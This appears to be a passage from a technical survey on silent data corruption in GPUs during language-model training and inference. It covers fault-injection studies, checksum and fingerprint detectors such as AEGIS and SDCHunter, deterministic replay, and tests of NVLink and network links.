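Fewer than 40% of the finite wrong values differed from the correct value in only one bit. Tung and colleagues cite reports of 72 to 98% for CPUs. The flips affected low bits more than high ones, and exponent bits least. The errors also came in clusters. GPUs run threads in groups of 32, and the wrong values tended to recur at regular intervals, such as every eighth or sixteenth output. A control fault often corrupted 20% to 75% of its processor's output.

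Many studies simulate hardware faults by flipping one random bit in one random value. This method produces too many enormous numbers, which makes a model look more fragile than it is. It also produces isolated errors where a real fault might corrupt a whole block of values, which makes the model look more robust than it is. The two biases don't necessarily cancel.

Many training systems check for NaN and infinity, which together make up only 1.01% of the wrong values. These checks may still catch a much larger share of faults, because each case of corruption contained about 24,000 wrong values on average, and a single NaN is enough to raise an alarm. NaN also spreads, because almost any arithmetic on it gives NaN again. But most wrong values are finite numbers, so a monitor can't rely on a typical one being recognizably wrong.

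Tung and colleagues simulated only stuck-at faults, although small delays are a more likely source of silent errors. They argue that errors from most local defects follow the same paths to the output and so leave similar patterns. This is plausible, but they didn't test it on delay faults. Their simulated GPU had two processors, while a full data-centre GPU has more than a hundred. Because the hardware stores the results of bfloat16 multiplication in FP32, they have no statistics on flipped bits in bfloat16 outputs.

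### Training on defective machines

In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) used real defective hardware, so they did not need to simulate realistic faults. A cloud provider lent them 15 machines that had failed its tests because of silent corruption. They paired each with a healthy machine, trained the same model on both with identical data and a fixed order of operations, and treated any difference between the two as an error.

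Errors accumulate, so the team needed to see where each one started. In the first experiment, they compared the two machines' results after every attention block and every feed-forward block (the two main components of each layer), then overwrote the defective machine's results with the healthy machine's. Twelve machines made errors. On the worst, 2.9% of the values from attention's forward pass were wrong; on several others, fewer than one in a hundred million were. The errors came in bursts, and some were very large.

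In the second experiment, the researchers let errors build up during a training step and corrected the weights at the end. The error in the gradient never exceeded 5.1% of the gradient's size. This looks reassuring, since gradients are noisy anyway.

Ma and colleagues then trained without corrections. The loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token, followed almost the same curve on every machine, but the weights drifted steadily away from those of the healthy model. One machine made no errors until step 450, after which its model began to drift quickly. Most of the models drifted at similar speeds, even though some machines made errors far more often than others. They infer that an error mainly shifts training onto a slightly different path, and that further training then widens the gap.

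They also fine-tuned an existing model, Mistral-7B, on six question-answering tasks. Most of the models fine-tuned on defective machines were about as accurate as those from the healthy machine. Their answers differed, but no more than when the team shuffled the training data differently on a healthy machine. The exception was on CosmosQA, a reading-comprehension task. The model scored 56.3% before fine-tuning, 90.8% after fine-tuning on the healthy machine, and 0% after fine-tuning on one of the defective machines. On that defective machine, the loss jumped near the end of the run, too late for training to recover. Similar jumps on two other machines came earlier and did no lasting harm, and the machine that produced the 0% model gave normal results on other tasks.

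These machines had all failed the provider's tests, so they may not resemble the defective machines that such tests miss. Each one also trained its model alone, whereas a large run might have one defective machine among thousands. Checking every block also slowed the accelerators and seems to have suppressed some errors. One machine made errors in every step when the team checked once per step, but only rarely when they checked each block. Zheng and colleagues also found that heavy monitoring lowered the error rate on two of ByteDance's defective GPUs.

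### Injecting faults into training

Researchers can't choose where or when an error occurs on a real machine, so Altenbernd and colleagues injected faults into models with 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion weights, each trained in bfloat16 on a single GPU. In their first tests, flipping mantissa bits or the sign bit had no noticeable effect on the final loss. Flipping the higher exponent bits had a noticeable effect, and flipping the highest ones led to NaN.

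A fault in the forward pass usually caused a brief disturbance, if any, while a fault in the backward pass could raise the gradient's norm (its overall size) from around 2 to as much as 10¹⁹. Training programs commonly guard against large gradients by clipping, which multiplies the whole gradient by τ/‖G‖ if its norm ‖G‖ exceeds a threshold τ. Clipping prevented most of the damage. But if the norm is infinite, τ/‖G‖ is zero, so the program discards the entire gradient and the weights keep moving on momentum from earlier steps. Altenbernd and colleagues point out that in a large run, one faulty GPU could waste the work thousands of others did in that step, although they tested only one GPU.

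The damage also depended on how often the fault occurred. For one of the more sensitive operations, the 60-million-weight model's loss after 1,000 steps was 4.30 without the fault and 7.38 with a fault in every step. A fault in one step in ten gave a loss of 4.77, one in a hundred gave 4.33, and one in a thousand had no visible effect.

Altenbernd and colleagues then built a detector that checks for sudden changes in the size of the weight updates and repeats the step when it finds one. In runs of 10,000 steps, faults raised the smallest model's loss from 3.50 to 3.61, which raised its perplexity (e to the power of the loss, so lower is better) from about 33 to 37. This set training back by the equivalent of 3,000 to 4,000 steps. With the detector, the loss returned to 3.50 and training ran about 1% slower. The test favoured the detector, because the team used faults that cause large disturbances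 and switched them off while the program repeated the step.

Tyagi and colleagues studied faults that recur throughout training, like those a permanent defect would cause. They ran 7,664 complete training runs of GPT-2 models with 124 million and 355 million weights. The table gives the results for the smaller model, including those for FP8, an 8-bit format.

| Format | Perplexity within 1% of normal | Perplexity off by more than 1% | Crashed |
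|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | about 72% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
| bfloat16 | about 67% | 6.3% | 26.9% |
| FP8 | about 58% | 0.5% | 41.9% |

Tyagi and colleagues rank FP8 as the most resilient format because the runs that finish nearly always turn out normally, but it is also the format that crashes most. With a fault in every step, the median FP16 run ended at a perplexity of 28.58, almost exactly the normal 28.54, but the worst 5% finished at 192 or higher without crashing. Which format is preferable depends on whether the operator is more worried about crashes, which waste time but are noticed, or about bad results that may go unnoticed.

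(The replayed patterns give extra weight to single-bit flips. Tung and colleagues found those to be in the minority, and several researchers worked on both studies.)

The teams disagree about which calculations are most vulnerable. Altenbernd and colleagues found the forward pass fairly robust. Tyagi and colleagues found that faults in forward outputs were among the most likely to crash a run, while faults in weight gradients did little harm, partly because averaging across 16 GPUs diluted them. The size of the faults probably explains some of the disagreement, since Altenbernd and colleagues flipped one bit position in one small part of the GPU, while Tyagi and colleagues corrupted patches of a matrix.

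### Which faults fade and which last

Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, separated the immediate effect of a fault from the effect that remains at the end of training. In two models of about 130 million weights each, they corrupted 100,000 values at a time in the output of one component during 1% of training steps.

In the forward pass, the effect of a fault depended mostly on which part of attention it corrupted. For each token, the network computes a query, a key and a value. It compares queries with keys to set how much each earlier token counts, then mixes the values in those proportions. Corrupted values caused large but temporary jumps in the loss. Corrupted queries and keys barely changed the loss at first but led to some of the largest differences at the end. Because the proportions always add up to 1, even a very wrong query can't produce an extremely large output. It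 produces a wrong mixture of ordinary values, which looks normal to a monitor but still teaches the model the wrong thing. In the backward pass, the choice of component mattered much less.

Xia and colleagues designed TrainSDC with three corresponding protections. It computes the queries and keys twice and compares short fingerprints of the results. It also checks for GPUs on which the size of the numbers changes unusually between the start and end of a block. For the backward pass, it multiplies the loss, and therefore every gradient, by 2¹⁵, then divides the gradients by the same factor before updating the weights.

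The multiplication changes the gradient's exponent bits, and so changes what a bit flip does. A gradient of 2⁻²⁰ has a stored exponent of 107, or 01101011. Exponent bit 4 is 0, so flipping it would make the gradient 65,536 times too large. After scaling, the exponent is 122, or 01111010. Bit 4 is now 1, so flipping it makes the gradient 65,536 times too small, which does far less harm because the gradient drops out of the update. Scaling doesn't help with flips in the highest exponent bit, which stays 0 unless the scaled gradient reaches 2.

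The team tested TrainSDC on two somewhat larger models, Llama 3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B, which they trained from random weights. The table shows how much the faults raised perplexity when each corrupted 10 or 100,000 values.

| Protection | Llama, 10 values | Llama, 100,000 values | Qwen, 10 values | Qwen, 100,000 values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.04 | training failed | 5.43 | training failed |
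| Check for NaN and infinity | 4.04 | 28.6 | 5.43 | 36.9 |
| Altenbernd and colleagues' detector | 2.49 | 1.25 | 3.24 | 1.14 |
| TrainSDC | about 0 | 0.17 | about 0 | 0.18 |

The NaN check made no difference to the small faults. With Altenbernd and colleagues' detector, small faults did more damage than large ones, presumably because the detector caught the large ones and repeated the step. TrainSDC's own size monitor caught only 17 of 48 small faults in Llama and 7 of 48 in Qwen when the team tested it separately. Scaling the gradients provided most of the protection against small faults.

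TrainSDC slowed training by 1.65% on Llama and 6.76% on Qwen. Xia and colleagues measured a slowdown of 11 to 12% for Altenbernd and colleagues' detector, whose designers had reported 1%, so the slowdown evidently depends on the implementation. More seriously, TrainSDC assumes that faults are transient, so its repeated calculation can miss a permanent defect.

### Faults while a model is in use

During inference, a wrong calculation usually affects one answer, but a flipped bit in a stored weight stays until the server reloads the model. Huang and colleagues used LLMFI to test three openly available models on 13 tasks, including mathematics and programming. Faults did the most harm while the model was processing the prompt or producing its first token. The server stores the intermediate results from the prompt and reuses them for every later token, so an error in them affects the whole answer.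 A wrong first token can also change the rest of the answer. Huang and colleagues suggest generating the first token twice and comparing the results, which adds little computation because it repeats only one token.

Altenbernd and colleagues report that, in earlier experiments by Sun and colleagues, larger language models were no more resilient to bit flips during inference than smaller ones. These experiments mostly concern accidental faults, whereas an attacker who could induce faults would target the most damaging bits.

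### When tolerance hides damage

Rounding can mask a small error. Networks also rescale their intermediate results, which can make a large error look small. Suppose a layer produces 4,096 values, all equal to 1, and a fault turns one of them into a million. A common form of rescaling divides every value by the root mean square of them all, here about 15,600. The wrong value becomes 64, which is large but plausible, and the other 4,095 shrink to 0.000064. A monitor that looks for huge numbers after the rescaling would miss the error, even though nearly everything else the layer computed has been lost.

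Zheng and colleagues tested how much corruption can go unnoticed in the training loss. They randomly changed 10% of the values in a model's calculations, by 1% in one run and by 10% in another. At first, the loss differed from an unmodified run's by less than 0.1, or under 5%, and the difference became harder to see as training went on.

This tolerance protects a model against a single transient fault during inference, because the fault does no harm if the answer stays the same. The effect of a fault in training is harder to judge, because the error may survive in the weights. Ma and colleagues showed with their reshuffled data that different weights are not in themselves a sign of damage. But Tyagi and colleagues tested models whose perplexity was close to normal despite faults in training, and found that they scored below fault-free models both at filling in missing words in children's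 stories and at working out what a pronoun refers to. A normal loss is therefore weak evidence that a model has escaped harm, and it is better to compare the model with several fault-free runs on the tasks people will use it for.

Tolerance of errors also lets a defective GPU stay in service, where its error rate is likely to rise. When Zheng and colleagues recorded all the intermediate values on defective GPUs, the first wrong value appeared well before the loss changed. An operator who waits for the loss to change may therefore save several corrupted copies of the model first, with no easy way to identify the last good copy.

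## Checking calculations while a model is being trained

To catch corruption before it reaches the saved copies of a model, an operator has to check the calculations during training. The most direct check is to do a calculation twice and compare the results. This works only if healthy hardware gives the same result both times, down to the last bit, which ordinary training programs do not guarantee.

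### Making a calculation repeatable

Rounding makes a sum depend on the order of addition, and in bfloat16 this happens even with small whole numbers. Between 256 and 512 the format can store only even numbers, so 257 has to become 256 or 258. It lies exactly halfway, and the usual rule for ties picks the neighbour whose last mantissa bit is 0, which is 256. The same three numbers therefore have two sums:

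(256 + 1) + 1 = 256 + 1 = 256

256 + (1 + 1) = 256 + 2 = 258

GPUs usually add in FP32 and round the total to bfloat16 afterwards, so real differences tend to be smaller. A bit-for-bit comparison fails on any difference, however small.

Several things can change the order of addition from one run to the next. One is batch size, though this is mainly a problem during inference. Zheng and colleagues describe the causes that matter in training and how ByteDance removes them.

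| Source of variation | What changes | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic operations, in which many threads add to the same place in memory | Threads add their numbers in whatever order they arrive | Make the threads add in a set order |
| Kernel selection, in which a library picks the fastest kernel | Another kernel may group the additions differently | Turn off automatic tuning and fix the choice |
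| Network topology | After a network card fails, an all-reduce may combine values in a different order | Fix the communication algorithm and the number of channels |
| Batch size | Grouping more requests together can change how a kernel splits up a sum | Use kernels that add in the same order for every batch size |

Training also involves deliberate randomness, such as shuffling the data. The program records the starting point of each random sequence so that a second run reproduces it. Engineers can then use deterministic replay, in which they restart from a saved copy of the model, repeat the same steps, and treat any differing bit as a sign of a fault.

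Zheng and colleagues measured a difference of less than 0.01% in the time per training step, and report that debugging took 70% less time. The 0.01% figure excludes the engineers' work, which included rewriting several kernels. Repeatable results can also be lost when the equipment changes. Khosla (2026), in *Calibrating the Checksum*, ran 44 test calculations repeatedly on one GPU and got identical bits every time, but cautions that this holds only for that combination of GPU, driver and software.

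Hardware faults can be hard to diagnose. In one case at ByteDance, engineers started ten training runs from the same saved copy, and the loss suddenly jumped in six of them. A programming error would normally cause a jump at the same step each time, but these jumps came at different steps, and the cause turned out to be a defective GPU. Repeating the run on a smaller cluster would not have helped find the fault. Zheng and colleagues found that going from 64 to 128 GPUs changed the loss more than adding a defective GPU did, because the software divided up the work differently.

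### A checksum for matrix multiplication

Repeating every calculation doubles the work. Huang and Abraham (1984), in *Algorithm-Based Fault Tolerance for Matrix Operations*, proposed a much cheaper check for matrix multiplication. Let **1** stand for a column of ones. Multiplying a matrix by **1** adds up each of its rows, and since the grouping of matrix products makes no difference in exact arithmetic,

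(AB)**1** = A(B**1**)

The left side multiplies the matrices and then adds up the rows of the result. The right side adds up the rows of B first and multiplies A by that single column. For example, take

A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]]

where each inner bracket is a row. The product is

AB = [[19, 22], [43, 50]]

and its row sums are 41 and 93. By the other route, the rows of B add up to 11 and 15, and multiplying A by this column gives 1×11 + 2×15 = 41 and 3×11 + 4×15 = 93. With matrices of 4,096 rows and columns, the full product takes about 69 billion multiplications, while A(B**1**) takes about 17 million.

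Suppose a fault turns the 22 into 26. The first row of the product then adds up to 45, but the other route still gives 41, so the check fails by 4. In the same check on the columns, the totals should be 62 and 72 but are 62 and 76. The error must be in the first row and second column, and subtracting 4 corrects it.

Two errors in the same row can cancel. If the first row becomes 23 and 18 instead of 19 and 22, it still adds up to 41 and the row check passes. The column check would catch these errors, since the columns now add up to 66 and 68. It takes at least four errors to get past both checks, as in [[23, 18], [39, 54]], where every row and column has the right sum. *V-ABFT* (Gao, Hua and Chen, 2026) describes another way to locate errors, which multiplies the entries in a row by 1, 2, 3 and so on before adding them. The correct first row gives 1×19 + 2×22 = 63, while the row with two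 errors gives 1×23 + 2×18 = 59, so this check also catches them.

Errors rarely cancel exactly by chance. Rounding is a much bigger problem in practice. Huang and Abraham already warned that rounding could cause false alarms. They left the numerical analysis to others and thought an alarm about a large rounding error was often better than an inaccurate result.

### Why low precision causes false alarms

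Suppose the two entries in a row should both be 257. In bfloat16, each rounds to 256, so the row adds up to 512. If the GPU carries out the other route in higher precision, it gets 514. The two results differ by 2 even though the hardware is healthy. An operator can set a threshold and ignore smaller differences, but then the check also misses any real fault that changes the result by less than the threshold.

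The classical threshold is K × u, where K is the number of products that go into each entry and u is the gap between 1 and the next number in the format. The formula is valid only when K × u is at most 0.01. For K = 4,096, K × u is about 0.0005 in FP32 but 32 in bfloat16, which is more than 3,000 times the limit.

Khosla describes how the checksum performed for Ma and colleagues, who had trained models on 15 defective machines. In bfloat16, it raised false alarms on healthy machines. In FP32, it missed the corruption on 14 of the 15 defective ones, apparently because the errors were small compared with the matrices. The FP32 result is poor, though perhaps not quite as poor as it looks, because three of the 15 machines had also made no errors in the team's block-by-block comparison, and a defective unit that only handles bfloat16 would not have been used in an FP32 test.

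Khosla measured about 80 million row differences from 20,000 multiplications on a healthy GPU and used them to estimate the threshold at which such a GPU would raise one false alarm per million multiplications. Khosla then flipped bits in the finished products to see what the check would catch. It caught 304 of 400 single-bit flips in the exponent (76%), short of the 90% target Khosla had set in advance. It caught none of 600 cases with flips in the lowest mantissa bits.

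Even one false alarm per million multiplications is a lot for a large training run. If 10,000 GPUs each do 1,000 multiplications per step, that rate would produce an average of ten false alarms per step.

Much of the rounding error comes from the last step, when the GPU converts its FP32 total to bfloat16. Gao and colleagues estimate that checking the result before this conversion lets the test detect errors about 1,000 times smaller. But the FP32 totals exist only inside the multiplication kernel, so engineers have to build the check into the kernel. Gao and colleagues did this on Huawei's Ascend processors, where it slowed multiplication by 12% on average. Their version also adapts the threshold to the spread of the numbers in each matrix, and it caught every flip in the top five exponent bits without a false alarm.

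### AEGIS: flag first, confirm later

AEGIS, a system Lei and colleagues built for ByteDance, also computes its checksums from the FP32 totals. In a test with artificial errors, these checksums detected nearly every error as large as the ordinary rounding difference. For checksums computed from bfloat16 results to do the same, the errors had to be about 10,000 times larger.

AEGIS treats a failed checksum as only a possible fault. It saves just enough data to repeat the suspicious part of the calculation, often one row of a matrix, and training continues. Later it repeats that part and compares the results bit by bit. Large models usually run as a pipeline, with successive layers on different GPUs, so each GPU spends some time waiting for others. AEGIS does most of its rechecking during these waits and reserves a short period at the end of each step for the rest.

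When a difference exceeds the threshold, AEGIS raises the threshold, for example by doubling it, and lowers it again after a quiet period. This limits the number of repeats, but frequent errors on a GPU could raise that GPU's threshold enough for AEGIS to miss some of them. To help catch such GPUs, AEGIS also compares GPUs that do the same work on different data at the end of each step. It reports any whose checksum difference is far outside the normal range, for instance a million times the level that 90% of them stay below.

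#### A check on attention

For attention, AEGIS uses a different identity. Let P be the matrix of attention proportions, with one row for each token. Attention multiplies P by the values V to produce its output O. In the backward pass, the GPU receives dO, the gradient with respect to the output, and computes the gradient with respect to the values:

dV = PᵀdO

Here Pᵀ is P with its rows and columns swapped. Multiplying from the left by **1**ᵀ, a row of ones, adds up each column of a matrix. Every row of P adds up to 1, so every column of Pᵀ does too, and **1**ᵀPᵀ = **1**ᵀ. It follows that

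**1**ᵀdV = **1**ᵀ(PᵀdO) = (**1**ᵀPᵀ)dO = **1**ᵀdO

In the backward pass of attention, the gradient for the values is dV = PᵀdO, where P holds the attention weights and dO is the gradient for the output. Each row of P adds up to 1, so each column of dV must have the same sum as the matching column of dO. Suppose there are two tokens, with P = [[1, 0], [0.25, 0.75]], and dO contains one number for each, 2 and 4. Then dV contains 1×2 + 0.25×4 = 3 and 0×2 + 0.75×4 = 3, and both columns add up to 6. If a fault changes the 0.75 to 0.5, dV contains 3 and 2, which add up to 5, and the check fails.

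This sum checks much of the attention calculation. To save memory, FlashAttention doesn't store P during the forward pass. In the backward pass it computes the scores again and normalises them with totals it saved earlier. If the scores come out differently the second time, the proportions no longer add up to 1. But if a query was already wrong before the forward pass, both passes use the same wrong query, so the proportions still add up to 1 and the check misses the error. Xia and colleagues found that wrong queries do some of the most lasting damage, so AEGIS needs its other checks to catch them.

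#### Fingerprints of repeated work

To save memory, training programs already discard many of the intermediate results of the forward pass and compute them again during the backward pass. AEGIS takes a fingerprint of the results each time, and any difference between the two fingerprints confirms an error.

The fingerprint uses the XOR operation, which compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. For the values 0110 and 1011, XOR gives 1101. If an error changes the second value to 1010, the fingerprint becomes 1100. XOR gives the same result whatever the order of the values and involves no rounding, so the check needs no threshold. It can miss two errors that flip the same bit position in different values, because the flips cancel.

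When the program repeats a chain of operations, AEGIS compares only the final results, because Lei and colleagues reason that an error anywhere in the chain will change the outcome. However, rounding can absorb a small error along the way, so the comparison misses it, and the backward pass may still use the wrong intermediate value to compute a gradient.

#### What AEGIS found in service

AEGIS identified 18 incidents of silent corruption on 13 faulty GPUs during 35 million GPU-hours of training at ByteDance. That is one faulty GPU per 2.7 million GPU-hours, or about one every 11 days for a job on 10,000 GPUs. Only three of the incidents caused a visible failure such as a NaN loss. AEGIS found 12 of the 18 using fingerprints and the other six using checksums and warnings.

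AEGIS slowed training by 0.86% in production, where it calculates only a sample of the checksums. When Lei and colleagues ran all of them on jobs with up to 1,024 GPUs, the average slowdown was up to 2.35%. Sampling is reasonable when a fault keeps recurring, but at a sampling rate of 10%, AEGIS would miss nine errors on average before catching one, and those nine may already have reached the model's weights.

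The first half of the deployment produced 13 incidents and the second half five. Lei and colleagues attribute the drop to the removal of faulty GPUs. They are probably right, but the numbers are small. If incidents were independent and occurred at a constant rate, the first half would have 13 or more of the 18 about one time in 20. The incidents were not independent, however, since some GPUs caused more than one.

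To look for faults that AEGIS had missed, the team also repeated whole training tasks from time to time and investigated unexplained crashes. They found one more faulty GPU, whose error occurred outside the main layers of the network, where AEGIS had no checks. AEGIS had therefore caught 13 of the 14 known faulty GPUs. The search may have missed others, because it compared the loss between runs, which small errors often leave unchanged.

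AEGIS seems to have raised a manageable number of false alarms. Of its 21 separate warnings, 11 came from GPUs with faults that the team could reproduce, and six came from a single GPU that looked suspicious for a month but passed every offline test. Three more came early in training, when the numbers in a model are less settled, and one is unexplained.

### SDCHunter: replaying the job that failed

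SDCHunter, the diagnosis system from Zheng and colleagues, starts when there is a visible problem, such as a crash or a jump in the loss. It then searches in two phases for the responsible GPU among thousands.

A large cluster trains many copies of the model at once, each on different text. Each copy runs on a group of GPUs, with its layers divided into stages on different GPUs. In the first phase, SDCHunter reloads the last saved copy, divides the groups into two halves and gives both halves the same text. Whenever one stage passes its results to the next, SDCHunter computes a short code (a hash) from them and compares it with the hash from the matching group in the other half. If the two differ, SDCHunter uses a third group on spare machines to determine which is wrong. This takes fewer than 100 training steps. The operator then removes the faulty group, and training resumes on the remaining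 machines within an hour.

In the second phase, which happens away from the training job, the suspect group and a healthy one repeat the step that went wrong, and SDCHunter compares their results layer by layer. The first difference shows which kernel failed and on which GPU. Engineers then run the same work repeatedly on that GPU to confirm the fault.

SDCHunter uses two phases because detailed checks are very slow. Zheng and colleagues measured the overhead of comparing hashes at different points. The coverage column apparently gives the share of intermediate results that the hashes cover.

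| Where SDCHunter takes a hash | Extra time | Coverage | What it can locate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where GPUs exchange results | 4.3% | 5.65% | The GPU |
| After every layer | 36.6% | 22.6% | The GPU, and partly the kernel |
| After every kernel | 683.9% | 73.8% | The GPU, the kernel and the wrong result |

With an overhead of 683.9%, a replay that normally takes an hour takes almost eight. Checks where stages exchange results cover little of the calculation directly, but a wrong result inside a stage usually affects what the stage passes on.

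Detailed checks can also hide the fault. Two of ByteDance's GPUs made fewer errors under heavy monitoring, probably because the extra work changed the timing inside the chips. The monitoring also produced NaNs that had not occurred in the original run. A clean result under heavy monitoring is therefore weak evidence that the GPU worked correctly without it.

SDCHunter has identified 40 defective GPUs at ByteDance. In a test with artificial faults, it detected 91% of them an average of three steps after they occurred, and it slowed training by 3.9%. Saving and comparing every result caught all of them immediately but made training more than ten times slower. Watching the loss caught 16% of them, after an average of 127 steps.

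The 16% matters because in production SDCHunter runs only after an alarm. It can find the GPU that caused a jump in the loss, but it never starts if the loss stays normal. AEGIS checks during ordinary training, without needing an alarm. ByteDance runs SDCHunter together with separate detection tools, which makes sense given this limitation.

### Group tests and full duplication

ByteRobust, an earlier ByteDance system that Wan and colleagues describe, also locates faulty machines by replay, but with less detail. Suppose machine 13 is defective in a cluster of 24 machines numbered 0 to 23. ByteRobust first divides the machines into six groups of four consecutive machines and has each group replay a smaller version of the job. The failure recurs in the group with machines 12 to 15. ByteRobust then regroups the machines by the remainder when their number is divided by six, and the failure recurs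 in the group with machines 1, 7, 13 and 19. Only machine 13 is in both groups, so two rounds are enough to identify it without testing any machine individually.

The method assumes that only one machine is defective and that it fails in both rounds. A machine that produces a visible error in half of its replays will fail in both rounds only a quarter of the time. If two machines are defective, four suspects can remain. ByteRobust also replays a model with fewer layers, and Zheng and colleagues object that a smaller model may not contain the kernels and input values that trigger the fault.

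This kind of replay takes a lot of computing when errors are rare. Zheng and colleagues estimate that finding a GPU with a visible error in 0.01% of steps would take about three times as much computing as training the model. In 19 large training jobs using ByteRobust, only 1.23% of failures required a two-round replay, because removing an obviously broken machine, restarting or undoing a recent code change fixed many of the others. Wan and colleagues still describe the overhead as significant and call for more efficient methods.

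Full duplication would avoid both the wait for an alarm and the search afterwards. Two sets of GPUs would train the same model on the same data and compare every result. But a run on 16,000 GPUs would then need 32,000, and a disagreement would not show which set was faulty. Identifying it by majority vote would require a third set. Huang and Abraham developed their checksum to avoid this extra hardware. AEGIS's full set of checks adds far less overhead than doubling the hardware, slowing training by 2.35%, but it leaves parts of the training program unchecked.

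### When both calculations are wrong

Repeating a calculation can miss a permanent fault if both attempts run on the same GPU. AEGIS takes its two fingerprints on one GPU, and it apparently repeats suspicious multiplications there too, because it relies on weights still in that GPU's memory. A multiplier that always gives the same wrong answer could therefore go undetected, unless the second attempt used a different part of the chip.

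Lei and colleagues report that every fault they observed was irregular. This may reflect the method as much as the faults, since AEGIS is best at confirming errors that change from one attempt to the next. Stress tests before training would also have removed many of the GPUs with consistent faults. Some of the GPUs that SDCHunter found did have consistent faults, giving a wrong result in every replay.

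Comparing different GPUs solves this problem as long as at least one of them is right. If they all make the same error, SDCHunter can't detect it by comparison, and engineers must rely on machines they already trust and the vendor's diagnostics. Zheng and colleagues consider this unlikely because defective GPUs are rare and fail independently. This reasoning holds for manufacturing defects and wear, but not for a flaw in the chip's design or a bug in a kernel, which every GPU in the cluster would share.

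The matrix checksum has an advantage here because it calculates the row sums in a second way, so a multiplier that is consistently wrong will usually make the two results disagree. But it only checks whether the GPU correctly multiplied the matrices it received. Suppose a programming error swaps the rows and columns of B in the earlier example. The GPU then multiplies A by [[5, 7], [6, 8]] and gets [[17, 23], [39, 53]], with row sums of 40 and 92. The second calculation uses the same wrong matrix, whose rows add up to 12 and 14. It also gives 1×12 + 2×14 = 40 and 3×12 + 4×14 = 92, so the check passes.

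## Testing the links between chips and machines

A GPU can multiply correctly and still give a wrong result if a number changes on its way from another chip. A link can also deliver every number intact but late, which delays thousands of chips working in lockstep. Engineers therefore test links for both speed and accuracy, and a slow link is often harder to find than a broken one.

### The paths and their tests

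Inside a server, a general-purpose connection called PCIe joins the processor to the GPUs and network cards. NVLink, a faster connection from NVIDIA, joins the GPUs to each other. In large AI clusters each GPU commonly has its own network card, which connects it to a switch at the top of the rack. Further layers of switches connect the racks. *SuperBench* (Xiong, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes how Microsoft tests these paths in its Azure cloud.

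| Path | Test |
|---|---|
| PCIe | Copy data from the processor's memory to the GPU and back |
| NVLink | Run an all-reduce among the GPUs of one server |
| Network card | Loopback, in which the card sends data to itself |
| Cables and switches | Transfer data between pairs of servers, then run all-reduce and similar operations across many |

The simplest test checks that every link is present and leads to the right device. Even this test needs a correct list of expected links. Dell's support article *PowerEdge* describes a server on which NVIDIA's diagnostic software reported a failure because only 12 of 18 NVLinks were active. Replacing the GPUs and the bridges between them did not help. The other six links were on standby, and the software had wrongly counted them as down.

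Speed has two components. Latency L is the delay before any data arrive, and bandwidth B is the amount of data per second after that. A message of size S takes about

T = L + S/B

Suppose a link has a latency of 5 microseconds and a bandwidth of 50 gigabytes per second (400 gigabits per second). Sending one kilobyte takes 5.02 microseconds, nearly all of it latency, while sending one gigabyte takes about 20,005 microseconds. If the latency doubled, the large transfer would take only 0.025% longer. Engineers therefore use tiny messages to measure latency and large ones to measure bandwidth.

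### Bit errors and how links repair them

Electrical noise or a damaged cable can make a receiver read a 0 as a 1. The bit error rate is the share of bits that arrive wrong. At a rate of 10⁻¹², a link that carries 400 gigabits per second has

4 × 10¹¹ × 10⁻¹² = 0.4 wrong bits per second

or one every two and a half seconds. A cluster with 16,000 such links would have about 200 billion wrong bits a year. To let only one of them through, the links would have to catch all the others.

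InfiniBand is a fast type of network common in supercomputers. Microsoft classes an InfiniBand link as defective if its error rate is above 10⁻¹². Xiong and colleagues report 35 times as many defective links in tropical data centres as in data centres at higher latitudes, and attribute the difference to heat.

One remedy is forward error correction, which works like ECC in memory and lets the receiver repair a few wrong bits without having the data sent again. An error rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it was measured before or after this repair.

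The other remedy is to detect an error and send the data again. A cyclic redundancy check (CRC) is the usual way to detect one. As an illustration in decimal numbers, suppose both sides have agreed on the divisor 97, and the message is 4217. The sender adds two digits that make the whole number divisible by 97, here 56, since 421,756 = 97 × 4,348. If 421,856 arrives instead, dividing by 97 leaves a remainder of 3, and the receiver asks for the message again. A real CRC uses binary numbers and a form of division without carrying.

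A 32-bit CRC catches every packet with a single wrong bit, and misses about one in 4.3 billion packets whose bits are thoroughly scrambled. The 200 billion errors are therefore harmless as long as they are isolated. Resending data also takes little bandwidth at this error rate, because the link resends only about one in 30 million packets of 4,096 bytes. If the cable deteriorates to an error rate of 10⁻⁶, about 3% of packets arrive damaged. The CRC still catches them, so the data remain correct, but the link slows down. Operators can spot such a cable by counting retransmissions.

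Like ECC, a CRC can't catch a number that was already wrong when the GPU sent it.

### NVLink errors on a supercomputer

NVLink uses a CRC too, and after an error it resends the data from the last good packet. In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) examined the error logs of Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. Over 895 days, its 448 A100 GPUs logged 1,922 NVLink errors, an average of one every 11 hours, and 42% of them affected two or more GPUs. An earlier version of the study counted 2,987 errors, 14% of which affected two or more GPUs, but the figures are not directly comparable because that version also included A40 GPUs and covered a slightly shorter period.

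Only 80 jobs encountered an NVLink error, and 43 of them (54%) failed. Cui and colleagues describe the 54% as the chance that an NVLink error leads to a job failure, but it is the share of affected jobs that failed. Many of the 1,922 errors must have hit links that no job was using, or hit the same job several times. Cui and colleagues also attribute any job failure within 20 seconds after a GPU error to that error, so some of the 43 jobs may have failed for other reasons. Delta's engineers considered most NVLink errors harmless.

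The H100 GPUs on Delta logged no NVLink errors in 146 days. Cui and colleagues ran a test to make sure the links were switched on. They suspect that the hardware and drivers have improved, but also that newer drivers may log errors differently. They could not check whether the logging had changed because NVIDIA does not publish the driver's source code.

### An all-reduce with a known answer

An all-reduce uses many links at once, and engineers can choose inputs for which they know the answer. If eight chips contribute the numbers 1 to 8, every chip must receive

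1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 + 7 + 8 = 36

In a ring all-reduce, the chips form a circle. If eight chips hold the numbers 1 to 8, chip 1 sends its 1 to chip 2, which adds its 2 and sends 3 to chip 3, and so on until chip 8 has 36. The total then travels round the circle to the other seven chips. With a large array, the chips divide the data into eight parts and start each part at a different chip, which keeps all the links busy. In total, each chip sends 1.75 times the size of its array.

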